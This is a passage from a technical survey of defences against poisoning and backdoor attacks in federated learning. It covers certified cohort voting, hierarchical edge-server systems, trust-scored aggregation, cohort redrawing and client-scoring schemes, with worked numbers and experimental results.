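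The guarantee follows from counting votes. Let $v_y$ and $v_z$ be the votes for the top two labels without an attack. The $f$ malicious clients belong to at most $f$ cohorts, and in the worst case each of those cohorts' models switches from $y$ to $z$. Label $y$ keeps at least $v_y - f$ votes, and $z$ gets at most $v_z + f$. In a tie, the label with the smaller index wins. The prediction therefore stands as long as

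$$f \le \left\lfloor \frac{v_y - v_z - t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $t$ is 1 if $z$ has the smaller index and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 100 cohorts vote on an image of a digit. Seventy models choose 3, twenty choose 8, and ten choose other digits. With 24 attackers, the worst possible result is 46 to 44, and 3 still wins. With 25, the vote could be tied at 45, and 3 would win because ties go to the smaller digit. With 26, the attackers could make 8 win by 46 to 44. If 70 models had chosen 8 and 20 had chosen 3, 25 attackers could have forced a tie that 3 would win, so the guarantee would cover only 24.

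By the same reasoning, an operator who sees a vote of 70 to 20 and is confident that at most 24 clients are malicious can conclude that the same label would have won without them.

### The same number of contaminated cohorts

Voting does not reduce the number of contaminated cohorts. If 1,000 clients form 100 cohorts of ten, 25 attackers contaminate at most 25 cohorts, and about 22 on average under random assignment, whether the cohorts send averages or train separate models.

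Voting limits the harm each contaminated cohort can do. One bad aggregate can move a plain average anywhere, and several can shift even a median in every round. In a vote, contaminated cohorts leave the other 75 models unchanged, and each can at most take one vote from the winner and give one to the runner-up, however large its updates were.

Voting tolerates no more attackers than a median over cohort averages. Even a unanimous vote of $g$ cohorts withstands at most $g/2$ attackers, or $n/(2m)$. But voting offers a stronger kind of guarantee, because it covers the predicted label. A median only keeps the parameters within the range of honest values, and a model with parameters in that range can still mislabel particular inputs.

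The guarantee therefore also covers backdoors. Cao, Zhang and colleagues found that certified accuracy was similar on test inputs with and without a trigger, because a small trigger rarely changes a clean model's prediction.

The guarantee is pessimistic in that it counts every contaminated cohort as lost, even if the cohort uses a robust rule that could withstand a single attacker. The guarantee doesn't use knowledge of the training algorithm, which Cao, Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation.

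### Sampled or disjoint?

The disjoint variant split 1,000 clients, 100 of them malicious, into 500 cohorts averaging two clients each. It reached 81% certified accuracy on MNIST when the data was evenly distributed across clients and 74% when the clients' data differed moderately.

The disjoint variant did better with few attackers because it counts votes exactly rather than estimating them, while the sampled variant did better with many because some attackers inevitably fall in the same subsets. If all 500 models agree, the formulas give a limit of 270 attackers for sampled pairs and at most 250 for disjoint cohorts.

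The sampled variant can't certify any prediction when there are too few models. With 20 models for CIFAR-10 photographs, even a unanimous vote gives a confidence bound of only 45% for the winning label, which is less than the majority needed.

### Small cohorts give more votes but worse models

For a fixed number of clients, smaller cohorts mean more votes, so each attacker controls a smaller share of them. But each model learns from fewer clients and makes more mistakes, so the vote gap between the top two labels shrinks.

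In *Harnessing Increased Client Participation with Cohort-Parallel Federated Learning*, Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2024) measured the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 200 clients whose data differed strongly. The average accuracy of a single cohort's model was 65.8% with four cohorts, 48.2% with 16, 27.6% with 64 and 17.3% when each client trained alone.

A vote can correct many individual mistakes, but only if enough models predict the right answer. *CARVY-FL* tests an extreme case in which each of 100 clients has images from only two of ten classes, so random cohorts may lack some classes. Each client first sends an update from one pass through its data. The method clusters these updates to infer which clients hold similar classes, then builds each cohort from clients in different clusters.

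The next table compares this with FLCert's random cohorts and with cohorts of similar clients. Each figure is the area under the curve of certified accuracy, in percent, against the number of malicious clients. A method that kept 80% certified accuracy for up to five attackers and then failed would score about 400.

| Cohorts | Random cohorts | Deliberately mixed cohorts | Cohorts of similar clients |
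|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 47 | 48 |
| 5 | 221 | 230 | 10 |
| 10 | 335 | 419 | 11 |
| 20 | 413 | 853 | 12 |
| 50 | 245 | 220 | 15 |
| 100 | 19 | 21 | 19 |

These results are for MNIST, with 500 training images per client. Twenty clients hold each digit, which explains the peak at 20 cohorts. With mixed cohorts of five clients, every model is trained on all ten digits. With 50 cohorts, at most 20 models are trained on any given digit, so most votes come from models that weren't trained on the correct one. Grouping similar clients fails for the same reason, since only four of the 20 models are trained on a given digit.

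With 50 images per client and 20 cohorts, certified accuracy stayed above 80% for up to five attackers with mixed cohorts and up to two with random ones. Accuracy without attackers was almost the same for both, at about 90%. Certified accuracy also varied much less between runs with mixed cohorts. With four attackers, its standard deviation was about one percentage point, compared with about ten for random cohorts.

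In tests with actual backdoor attacks, mixed cohorts did better than random ones against six or eight attackers but sometimes worse against ten or eleven. The experimenters put each attacker in a different mixed cohort, so ten attackers affected ten cohorts, or half of the votes. Under random grouping, ten attackers affected only 8.7 cohorts on average.

*CARVY-FL* acknowledges that attackers can influence their own placement by manipulating the first update. The guarantee also assumes that clean cohorts keep the same members during an attack, but a false update could change the clusters and reassign honest clients too, which might alter many votes at once. Even without an attack, clustering errors changed the number of cohorts from 20 to 25 in two runs on clothing images. Assigning clients by a hash of their user ID avoids this risk because the hash doesn't depend on what clients send.

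### What voting costs

Training cohort models need not require more work from each client. In one of FLCert's comparisons, each client took part in about 100 rounds, whether it helped train one shared model or one of 500 cohort models. Certified accuracy with 100 malicious clients was 73% in this comparison, close to the 74% achieved with longer training. Overlapping subsets require more work because each client trains several models. In the 2021 experiment with 500 subsets, a client belonged to five of them on average.

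Prediction takes more storage and computation, because every model has to be kept and run on every input. Cao, Zhang and colleagues suggest compressing the models and running them in parallel. Without attackers, the vote was also less accurate than a single model trained on all clients.

Disjoint cohorts can in principle use secure aggregation if each cohort trains by plain averaging, though cohorts of two would get little privacy from it. *CARVY-FL* also requires access to each client's individual first update.

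Voting doesn't produce a single model that a phone could run in place of all the cohort models. Dhasade and colleagues get one through knowledge distillation. The cohort models score a public set of unlabelled images, and the server trains a new model to reproduce a weighted average of their scores. On the same CIFAR-10 task, the new model reached 69.8% accuracy with four cohorts, compared with 70.4% for ordinary federated learning, and training took 218 hours instead of 413. With 200 cohorts of one client each, accuracy fell to 47.9%.

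Dhasade and colleagues designed this method for speed, and the voting guarantee doesn't apply to it because one malicious cohort can submit a model that outputs enormous scores and dominate the average. Training the new model on the winning labels instead would limit each cohort to one vote per image. But a single changed label can affect what the new model learns, so the model would be certain to stay the same only if the guarantee held for every training label.

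### Votes on actions

Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, extended disjoint cohorts to agents that learn how to act. Each cohort trains a policy, which chooses an action in each situation. If there are only a few possible actions, the policies vote and the half-gap rule applies unchanged. If actions are continuous, such as the force to apply to a cart, the system takes their geometric median. With $f < g/2$, an attack can shift the chosen action by at most

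$$\frac{2(g-f)}{g-2f}\,w,$$

where $w$ is the largest distance between any policy's action and the combined action without an attack. This is the factor $C_\alpha$ from Byzantine gradient descent, with $\alpha = f/g$. For five cohorts, the bound is $2.7w$ with one attacker and $6w$ with two.

The experiments used far more attackers than these guarantees cover. Nine of 30 agents were malicious, and the server formed five cohorts, so a vote could certify robustness to at most two attackers. Random assignment would put at least one attacker in 4.5 of the five cohorts on average. Even so, in a task where a cart balances a pole, the ensemble kept the full reward of 500 under an attack that reduced a single robustly trained policy to 101. The robust rule inside each cohort must have provided much of the protection, because the ensemble remained vulnerable when cohorts used plain averaging.

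### More attackers than the votes can cover

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) tests FLCert beyond its guarantee. With ten cohorts, the guarantee can cover at most five attackers, but the test added 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones. The strongest attack raised the error on MNIST from 3.3% to 88.1%, although seven other attacks with the same number of fake clients left it below 7%.

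Cao and Gong (2022) point out in *MPAF* that the 2021 guarantee assumes a bounded number of compromised genuine clients and does not consider fake ones. An attacker can create many fake clients cheaply by running phone emulators on one computer. With disjoint cohorts, each fake client still changes at most one vote, but the number of fake clients the vote can withstand depends on the number of cohorts, not the number of clients. If a million clients form 500 cohorts, 251 fake clients in different cohorts, about 0.025% of the total, can overturn even a unanimous vote.

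Certified results also remain limited to fairly simple tasks. *CARVY-FL*, from August 2026, uses small images of digits and clothing and leaves more complex datasets, larger models and other kinds of heterogeneity to future work.

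## What changes when cohorts are fixed by edge servers?

Assigning clients to cohorts at random, or by a hash of the user ID, keeps attackers from choosing their cohorts. With edge servers, a client's location or network connection determines its cohort, and the client may stay in that cohort throughout training.

Operators accept this because it saves communication with the central server. Alqattan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security Assessment of Hierarchical Federated Deep Learning*, describe a city where cars, watches, drones and phones jointly train an image classifier. The system uses servers close to the clients for their quick response and a distant data centre for its greater computing power.

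### One hundred clients under ten edge servers

Suppose each of ten edge servers has ten clients, and ten of the 100 clients are malicious. If clients were assigned to servers at random, an average of 6.7 cohorts would contain at least one malicious client. Every cohort would contain exactly one about once in 1,700 assignments, and a single cohort would contain all ten about once in 1.7 trillion. Both extremes are realistic when cohorts are fixed by region. Malware that spreads through one factory could take over a whole region's cohort, and an attacker with a device in every region could reach all ten cohorts.

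Edge servers also add a point of attack, because whoever controls one can replace the report for its whole region, even if all ten clients are honest.

To compare these cases, suppose every honest client sends 1, every attacker sends −9, and a compromised edge server reports −9. The table gives the final result for different rules at the two levels.

| Attack | Average at both levels | Average at the edge, median at the centre | Median at the edge, average at the centre | Median at both levels |
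|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attackers in one region | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One attacker in every region | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One compromised edge server | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the attackers fill one region, no rule inside that region can help, because it has no honest members. A median at the central server still works, because only one of the ten regional reports is bad. When the attackers are spread across regions and the edge servers take averages, all ten reports are contaminated and a central median fails. Using a median inside each region instead of an average solves this problem. An operator who doesn't know where the attackers are therefore needs a robust rule at both levels.

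A compromised edge server looks the same to the central server as a region full of attackers, but the attacker needs only one machine. By the formula for repeated medians, using medians at both levels withstands up to 24 malicious clients, however they are distributed among the edge servers. It withstands only four compromised edge servers.

A compromised edge server can also ignore any size limit it is supposed to enforce on its clients' updates. The central server can clip the edge reports, but this is a weaker limit. With a clipping length of $C$, one client among 100 can contribute at most $C/100$ to a plain average, while one edge server among ten can contribute up to $C/10$.

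### Honest regions that look like attackers

In the table, all honest clients agree. Real regions differ, and averaging within a region doesn't remove the differences between regions. Let $V_w$ be the variance among clients in the same region and $V_b$ the variance between the regions' true averages. The average of a region with $m$ clients then has variance

$$V_b + \frac{V_w}{m}, \qquad\text{compared with about}\qquad \frac{V_b+V_w}{m}$$

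for a random cohort of the same size. If both variances are 1 and $m = 10$, the regional average has a variance of 1.1 and the random cohort's average 0.2. Adding more clients to each region shrinks only the second term.

As with fixed batches of clients, a central server that takes the median can ignore an honest region with unusual data in every round. The wider spread of values across regions also lets attackers send more extreme values without standing out. If nine regions report values near 1 and an honest tenth region reports 4, a false report of 3 is less unusual than the honest 4.

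The central server could shuffle the edge servers' reports and average them in pairs, as in bucketing. But with ten reports, one compromised edge server would then contaminate one of five inputs instead of one of ten.

### Two, three and four levels

Alqattan and colleagues tested whether adding levels between the clients and the central server makes training safer. Their two-level system connected 100 clients directly to a central server. The three-level system put 20 edge servers in between, with five clients each. The four-level system added four regional servers, each covering five edge servers. Every server took a plain average. One, five or ten of the clients were malicious, and the tasks were to classify digits, clothing and photographs.

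Backdoors succeeded most often in the system with four levels, less often with three and least often with two. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed, so it would not have revealed the attack. The attack worked even better when all the malicious clients were in an area covered by two edge servers, probably because a client there can report to both servers and contaminate both cohorts. Neural cleanse, a defence that repairs the finished model by removing neurons the attack may have affected, greatly reduced the success rate.

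The results were different for untargeted attacks. Ten clients training on random wrong labels raised the error rate on digits by only 0.2 percentage points. When ten clients reversed the signs of their model's parameters, the two-level system lost a lot of accuracy, while the three- and four-level systems lost much less.

Every system had the same number of clients and the same malicious share, but clients trained for more rounds in deeper systems. The central server ran 20 rounds in each system. Edge servers ran two rounds for every round of the level above, and regional servers ran three. Clients therefore trained for 20 rounds with two levels, 40 with three and 120 with four.

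That difference matters because averaging the cohort averages gives the same result as averaging all the updates directly, as in the nine-client example, if every server averages once and weights its inputs by the amount of data behind them. The differences between the systems must therefore come mainly from the repeated rounds at the lower levels, not from the extra levels themselves. With four levels, there were six times as many rounds in which honest clients could recover from crude sabotage and backdoor attackers could plant their trigger. Alqattan's thesis, *Security of Distributed and Federated Deep Learning Systems* (2025), likewise concludes that more frequent aggregation speeds up training but strengthens targeted attacks. To isolate the effect of depth, an experiment would have to give clients the same number of training rounds in every system.

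The results for compromised edge servers, which reversed the signs of the models they reported, are harder to interpret because the paper's text and chart label the number of compromised servers differently. Alqattan and colleagues state that ten compromised servers raised the three-level system's error by at most 0.4 points on digits and clothing, and both systems' error by 3 to 4 points on photographs. But ten is half of the 20 edge servers, so in a plain average the reversed models would roughly cancel the others, and training should collapse. The chart labels the same values as percentages, and 10% would be only two servers. Two reversed models out of 20 would shrink the average to about 80% of its honest size, which would disrupt training much less.

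### Telling malicious edge servers apart

In a follow-up, *Analysis of deep learning under adversarial attacks in hierarchical federated learning*, Alqattan, Snasel and colleagues (2025) examined whether malicious edge servers stand out from honest ones. The experiment, which the thesis describes in detail, again had 100 clients and 20 edge servers, now in four regions of five servers each. Half of the edge servers were malicious, either because an attacker controlled them directly or because their clients were malicious. In the "regional" attack, the malicious servers filled two regions. In the "distributed" attack, the four regions had five, three, two and no malicious servers.

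The researchers gave each pair of edge servers a single score that combined four measures of how much their models differed. An algorithm then used the scores to sort the servers into two clusters. The table shows how well separated the clusters were, on a scale where 1 means perfect separation and values near 0 mean the clusters overlap. Each range covers three datasets, and the ranges in the last two columns also cover four attacks.

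| System | No attack | Regional attack | Distributed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels | 0.36–0.55 | 0.77–0.93 | 0.73–0.94 |
| Four levels | 0.57–0.60 | 0.72–0.93 | 0.56–0.74 |

With four levels and a distributed attack, the clusters were hardly clearer than with no attack, and some malicious servers clustered with honest ones. This is probably because each regional server averages its five edge servers' models and sends the result back to all of them. Honest and malicious servers in the same region then start from the same model and become more alike. Even without an attack, edge servers in the four-level system were more similar within regions than between them.

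Even if the clusters were clear, you couldn't tell from their sizes which one is honest when half of the servers are malicious. Agreement between the models isn't a sign of safety either. They differed less on average under attack than without one, because the malicious updates pulled in a common direction.

### Filtering inside each region

An edge server sees its clients' individual models, so it can remove suspicious ones before averaging. In *SHFL*, a defence by Tavallaie, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2024), each edge server measures how far each client's model is from the current global model. It discards the $a$ farthest, where $a$ is an estimate of the number of attackers in the region. It then picks clients at random from the rest, so that those with typical data don't dominate, and averages their models.

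A single value of $a$ can't fit every placement. If ten attackers are scattered at random over ten regions of ten clients, on average 2.6 regions have two or more attackers and 3.3 have none. With $a = 1$, the average number of attackers per region, the filter would miss attackers in the regions that have two or more and discard an honest client in each region that has none. If all ten attackers were in one region, the filter would remove one of them and keep nine.

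*SHIELD*, by Siriwardhana, Porambage and colleagues (2025), also defends hierarchical systems against malicious clients. The University of Oulu's summary of Siriwardhana's thesis, *Robust federated learning for resilient distributed networking*, appears to describe the same method. Each edge server clusters its clients' updates, filters out outliers and aggregates the clusters. The central server then selects the best cluster to build the global model.

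Unlike random grouping, clustering by similarity tends to put attackers who send similar updates in the same cluster, which leaves more of the other aggregates clean. But honest clients with unusual data may also form their own cluster, and a server that selects only the best cluster may leave them out. Siriwardhana and colleagues report that SHIELD stops poisoning attacks with a negligible effect on normal performance.

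### Weighting the regions

SHFL adds a second defence at the central server, in case an attacker gets past the filter. Each region $i$ receives a score

$$x_i = \frac{D_i}{\min_j D_j}\cdot\frac{\max_j b_j}{b_i},$$

where $D_i$ is the amount of data behind its report and $b_i$ is the distance between its model and the current global model. A region scores higher if it used more data or stayed closer to the global model. The server then chooses the weights $w_i$ that maximise $\sum_i x_i \ln(1+w_i)$, with a fixed total and a minimum for each weight. In the main experiments, ten regions shared a total of 10 and the minimum was 0.1. As long as no region is at the minimum, the solution is

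$$w_i = \frac{2x_i}{\bar x} - 1,$$

where $\bar x$ is the average score. A region with an average score gets a weight of 1, and one with about half the average drops to the minimum. Suppose all regions have the same amount of data and one lies twice as far from the global model as the other nine. Its weight falls to 0.1, so its share of the new global model falls from 10% to 1%. This happens whether the region is malicious or just has unusual data. A 1% share is also no protection against a report of unlimited size.

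Tavallaie and colleagues tested SHFL with 100 clients under ten edge servers, and 30 of the clients trained in each round. The malicious clients were placed at random. They trained their models to make more errors, then scaled their updates to the length of the global model. The table gives the highest accuracy in 100 rounds, in percent, with ten malicious clients and data that differed greatly between clients.

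| Dataset | Plain average, no attack | Plain average | Multi-Krum | Trimmed mean | SHFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 88 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 78 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 76 | 10 | 29 | 10 | 70 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50 | 11 | 31 | 10 | 49 |

When clients had similar data, all four methods reached at least 95% accuracy on digits under the same attack. SHFL's advantage was large when clients' data differed, but it may not come from the hierarchy. The other methods ran in a two-level system, and Tavallaie and colleagues didn't test SHFL's distance filter there. Because placement was random, they also didn't test SHFL with attackers filling a region.

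They also published the weights from three rounds in which two attackers, in different regions, had passed the filter. In the third round, both regions fell to the minimum weight, as intended, but in the first two they had the highest weights of all ten regions. Together they made up 34% of the global model in the first round and 29% in the second, compared with 20% under equal weights. If the regions used equal amounts of data, the poisoned models must have been closer to the global model than the honest ones in those two rounds. Distance measures how much a model has changed, and honest models change a lot early in training.

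### Trusted data in every region

Trusted data offer another way to judge updates. *FLTrust* (2020), the rule that Kasyap and colleagues also ran under encryption, compares each client's update $u_i$ with a reference update $u_0$ from the server's own small dataset. The client's update gets a trust score

$$s_i = \max\big(0,\ \cos(u_i, u_0)\big),$$

which is 1 if it points in the same direction as the reference and 0 if it points sideways or backwards. The server rescales all updates to the length of $u_0$ and averages them, using the scores as weights. An honest client whose data differ from the server's can get a low score, so FLTrust has trouble when clients are very different.

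*FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) moves this check to the edge servers, called fog nodes. Each fog node computes the scores locally, using its own trusted dataset that resembles its clients' data, and sends one update to the central server. This relies on clients in the same region having similar data, even if regions differ, as when people in one US state talk more like each other than like people in another.

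Trusted data also limits the damage when attackers fill a region, where a filter that compares clients with each other has no honest majority to rely on. Under FLTrust's rule, the region's combined update can't be longer than the reference update or point away from it, because only updates that point at least partly the same way as the reference get a positive weight. The attackers can still make the region's contribution useless or skew its direction.

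Rassou and Gonzalez divided 100 clients into ten groups. Half of each client's images came from one class, shared by the whole group. Twenty clients were malicious. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. The "Krum" and "trim" attacks use updates designed to defeat Krum and the trimmed mean, and the scaling attack is an amplified backdoor. SCAFFOLD is a training method that corrects for each group's drift towards its own best model.

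| Attack | FLTrust | FoggyTrust, averaging at the centre | FoggyTrust, SCAFFOLD at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 54.0 | 55.0 |
| Wrong labels | 52.8 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| Krum attack | 32.1 | 48.4 | 49.2 |
| Trim attack | 32.6 | 51.7 | 52.3 |
| Scaling attack | 50.4 | 52.1 | 55.6 |

FoggyTrust gained 16 to 20 points against the two crafted attacks but did slightly worse against wrong labels. Rassou and Gonzalez explain that updates from wrongly labelled data look plausible, and that a fog node with only ten clients has less room for error than a server with 100. On digits and clothing, the two methods were mostly within a few points of each other.

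The comparison also gave FoggyTrust ten times as much trusted data as FLTrust, with 100 examples at each of the ten fog nodes instead of 100 in total. Splitting 100 examples among the nodes lowered FoggyTrust's accuracy on digits without an attack from 96.3% to 78.8%, below FLTrust's 95.2%. The gains on CIFAR-10 may therefore depend on the operator collecting clean data in every region.

A test on wildlife photographs used three regions that were not designed to be uniform: a semi-desert, a savanna and a grassland. Six of the thirty clients were malicious. Under the trim attack, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 43.0%, while FoggyTrust's fell only from 64.6% to 60.3%. But plain averaging was more accurate than both, with and without attackers. Rassou and Gonzalez suspect that weather, daylight and camera position vary so much within each region that local trust scores become unreliable.

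### If the edge server is dishonest

SHFL and FoggyTrust both assume honest edge servers. SHFL's edge servers run the filter and report how much data their clients used, and the central server can't check the filtering or the reported amounts. Suppose nine honest regions have equal amounts of data and the tenth region's edge server reports ten times as much as each of them, while its model is no farther from the global model than theirs. SHFL's formula would give the tenth region's model 91% of the weight in the global model, compared with 53% under ordinary weighting by data.

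FoggyTrust doesn't score the fog nodes, so with plain averaging at the centre, one dishonest node can set the result to any value, as a single client can in ordinary federated learning. SHIELD's attacker likewise controls only clients, and the filtering runs on the edge servers. The central server might reject a false report when it chooses the best cluster, but SHIELD isn't designed to catch a dishonest edge server.

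RoHFL, a four-level design for connected vehicles that Alqattan describes, does account for compromised edge servers. Its edge servers are roadside units that report to mobile base stations. The system compares the direction of updates from vehicles and roadside units with that of the base stations' combined updates, and gives each vehicle and roadside unit a trust score. It can then exclude a compromised roadside unit, but the base stations have to be honest.

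*Byzantine-resilient Collaborative Hierarchical Non-Bayesian Learning* (Mclaughlin, Ding and colleagues) avoids relying on intermediate servers. It studies a simpler problem than model training, in which agents in several sub-networks try to identify which of a few hypotheses is true. Agents exchange estimates within their sub-network. From time to time, the central server directly queries at least $2F+1$ randomly chosen agents, where $F$ is the largest number of attackers the method allows for. The server drops the $F$ highest and $F$ lowest answers, averages the rest and sends the result to the sub-networks that can't learn reliably on their own.

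All honest agents provably find the truth eventually, wherever the attackers are, even if attackers are the majority in some sub-networks. This requires at least $F+1$ sub-networks that can each learn on their own despite $F$ attackers, and each of these must have more than $3F$ members. For 100 agents in ten equal sub-networks, the guarantee therefore covers at most three attackers.

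## Does redrawing the cohorts each round help?

When location determines each client's edge server, cohorts often keep the same members throughout training. A system that assigns clients itself, with or without edge servers, can draw new cohorts every round. Redrawing changes how contamination is spread over rounds and over honest clients, but not its average level. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and random cohorts of five, an average of 8.3 of the 20 cohorts contain at least one attacker, however often the server redraws them.

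### Who shares a cohort with an attacker

In this example, about 32 of the 90 honest clients share a cohort with an attacker in an average round. If the cohorts are fixed, the same clients are affected every time, and a median may exclude their data throughout training. If the server redraws the cohorts each round, every honest client has a 35% chance of sharing one with an attacker in any round. The chance that a given client is never in a cohort without an attacker in ten rounds is $0.35^{10}$, or about one in 35,000.

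Redrawing also stops attackers from relying on a favourable placement. Someone who knows a fixed arrangement and can choose which clients to compromise could pick one in each of ten cohorts and control half of the server's inputs for the whole run.

That protection depends on when the attackers learn their cohorts. In bucketing, the server shuffles the updates after receiving them, so attackers have to choose their updates before they know their cohorts. Under secure aggregation, cohort members usually exchange keys before they send their updates. Ten colluding attackers can then compare partners, see that no two of them share a cohort, and conclude that they are in ten of the 20 cohorts. They can behave honestly until such a round comes up, then attack.

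### One bad round in ten

To find how often that happens, count the placements that put the attackers in ten different cohorts. There are $\binom{20}{10}$ ways to choose the cohorts and five places in each, out of $\binom{100}{10}$ ways to place ten attackers:

$$q = \frac{\binom{20}{10}\,5^{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.104 .$$

In these rounds, half of the aggregates are contaminated and the median has no clean majority. If the server draws new cohorts independently for $T$ rounds, the chance of at least one such round is

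$$1-(1-q)^T,$$

which is 67% for ten rounds and 99.6% for fifty. In 1,000 rounds, the server should expect about 104 of them.

Drawing the cohorts only once gives the same expected number of bad rounds as redrawing them each round, but with a 90% chance that no round is bad and a 10% chance that every round is. The better choice depends on how much harm one bad round can do. If attackers can set the aggregate to any value, one bad round may be enough to wreck the model, and redrawing raises the chance of at least one from 10% to nearly certain. If the server limits the length of each training step, a bad step among roughly nine good ones may do little lasting damage. Redrawing is then safer than a 10% risk of having no good steps. In the earlier test of Muon, which fixes the step size, training survived even though most shuffles gave attackers a majority of the inputs.

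The risk rises steeply with each additional attacker. The next table is for 100 clients in 20 cohorts.

| Malicious clients | Chance of no clean majority in one round | Chance of at least one such round in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 67% |
| 11 | 31% | 98% |
| 12 | 54% | over 99.9% |

With cohorts of four, ten attackers can contaminate at most ten of the 25 cohorts, so a majority always stays clean. A larger system may not need cohorts this small. With ten times as many clients and attackers, cohorts of five have about a one in ninety million chance of losing the clean majority at least once in 1,000 rounds.

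### Sampling clients from a larger population

These figures are for the case where the same clients take part in every round. If the server samples its clients from a larger population, the number of attackers varies too.

In their work on client sampling, Allouah and colleagues start with the extreme case of one client per round. Training can then succeed only if the server never picks a malicious client, which has probability $(1-\delta)^T$. With 10% malicious clients ($\delta = 0.1$) and 100 rounds ($T = 100$), that is about one in 38,000.

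For larger samples, they require that the attackers stay a minority in every round of training. Their earlier formula bounded the malicious share of a sample by any chosen level. Setting that level near one half gives a sample size that is large enough with probability at least $p$:

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{2\ln\big(4T/(1-p)\big)}{-\ln\big(4\delta(1-\delta)\big)} \right\rceil + 2 .$$

With 10% malicious clients and $p = 99\%$, the server needs 26 clients per round for 500 rounds and 29 for 1,500. The number of rounds has little effect because it enters the formula through a logarithm. The malicious share has a larger effect, and raising it to 20% increases the requirement for 500 rounds to 57 clients per round.

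The formula gives a conservative sample size. In an experiment on handwritten characters with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, training for 500 rounds failed only when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients. Allouah and colleagues also prove that samples below a certain size are too small in a large population. They describe this lower limit as matching the formula up to a constant factor, but that factor is large. With 10% malicious clients, 500 rounds and $p = 99\%$, the proof rules out only samples of one or two clients.

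Sampling more clients than the minimum keeps the attackers' share of the sample closer to their share of the population, which lowers the error they can cause, but the benefit eventually levels off. With 1,000 clients, 20% of them malicious, sampling about a fifth of the clients in each of 500 rounds is enough to bring the error down to the best possible order.

These sample sizes are for single updates, and cohorts leave less room for an unlucky sample. The table below compares two systems in which 10% of clients are malicious. One uses the same 100 clients every round, while the other samples 100 from a very large population. Both form new random cohorts each round. (For cohorts of three, the figures use 99 clients.)

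| Clients per cohort | No clean majority, same clients | No clean majority, sampled clients | At least one such round in 500, sampled clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | under 0.0001% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25% | 71% |
| 4 | 0 | 5.3% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 10% | 27% | nearly 100% |

With exactly ten attackers, cohorts of four always keep a clean majority. When the server samples clients, they lose it about once in 19 rounds, because some samples contain 13 or more attackers. Keeping a clean majority in every round would require using pairs or sampling far more clients.

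### Buffers that stay fixed

Redrawing requires a full set of updates to shuffle, but in asynchronous training the server doesn't wait for slow clients, so updates arrive one at a time. Yang and Li (2020), in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, group them with buffers. Each client's ID number determines its buffer, and the server averages the gradients that arrive in each buffer. Once every buffer holds at least one gradient, the server applies a robust rule to the buffer averages, updates the model and empties the buffers.

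Fixed assignment confines a malicious client's gradients to one buffer, even if the client sends them much more often than honest clients do. If the server put each arriving gradient into a random buffer, one fast attacker could contaminate all of them.

For a median, Yang and Li recommend $2f+1$ buffers, so that most contain no attackers wherever the $f$ attackers are. With ten attackers among 100 clients, that means 21 buffers of four or five clients. More buffers make updates less frequent, since the server waits for the slowest one. If no update happens within a set time, the server empties all buffers and evenly divides the clients still responding among them.

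Karimireddy and colleagues call Yang and Li's fixed buffers very similar to bucketing, though they designed bucketing for clients whose data differ. Fixed buffers don't mix such clients over time, and Yang and Li's error bound includes a term for differences between clients' data, which doesn't shrink with more training. Yang and Li distributed the training data evenly and at random among 30 clients, so they didn't test the case where fixed membership should hurt most.

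In *Tight Convergence Rates for Online Distributed Linear Estimation with Adversarial Measurements*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of grouping on a small problem. Seven workers, one of them malicious, each measured a different combination of four unknown averages, such as delays on a computer network. When all workers reported together, the server redrew buckets of up to three workers at every step. When they reported one at a time, it used mostly fixed buffers of the same size.

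The experiment doesn't show which grouping is better, because the two never ran under the same conditions. It also couldn't show a difference in the number of contaminated groups, since a single attacker always contaminates one. Roy and colleagues were mainly testing their own method, which keeps a running average for each worker and needs no groups. It matched or outperformed the grouped methods, especially when the workers' measurements differed most.

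### Scoring clients by the cohorts they appear in

Redrawing the cohorts each round also gives the server a way to identify attackers it can't observe directly, because an attacker contaminates every cohort it joins, while an honest client is in a contaminated cohort only some of the time.

In the master's thesis *Securing Multi-Layer Federated Learning* (York University, Toronto), Gouge (2025) bases a defence on this difference. Clients join random cohorts in each round, and an edge server averages each cohort's models. The central server then checks the averages with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder learns from cohort averages collected during a run without attackers, so it should reconstruct normal averages well and contaminated ones badly. If the reconstruction errors in a round vary much more than they did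 without attackers, the server flags each cohort whose error is above the round's average.

Each member of a flagged cohort gains one point, and each member of an unflagged cohort loses one. The server removes a client whose score reaches a threshold $t$. To set it, Gouge takes the worst-case share of contaminated cohorts, $c$, and the highest acceptable chance of removing an honest client, $p_m$:

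$$t = \left\lceil \frac{\ln p_m}{\ln c} \right\rceil .$$

With 100 clients in pairs and 30 attackers, $c$ is 30/50, and a 1% limit gives a threshold of ten.

For pairs, this is stricter than necessary, because an honest client's partner is malicious only 30% of the time, not 60%. For cohorts of four, no threshold is high enough to satisfy the formula, because 30 attackers can contaminate all 25 cohorts, making $c = 1$.

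Keeping the threshold at ten shows how cohort size affects the scores. If the flags were always correct, every attacker would reach ten points in round ten. An honest client would do so only if it had shared a cohort with an attacker in all ten rounds.

| Clients per cohort | Chance that an honest client shares a cohort with an attacker | Honest clients removed by round ten, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
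| 2 | 30% | under 0.001 |
| 4 | 67% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 84% | 13 |

The thesis also describes a Bayesian version for a server that knows the share of attackers and how accurate its flags are. The server uses each client's history of flags to estimate how likely that client is to be malicious. But the calculation assumes that honest clients are always in clean cohorts, so it overstates how strongly a flag indicates an attacker. If flags are right 90% of the time for both clean and contaminated cohorts, the calculation makes a flag nine times as likely for an attacker as for an honest client. In the example with pairs, the true ratio is only 2.6, because honest clients often have malicious partners.

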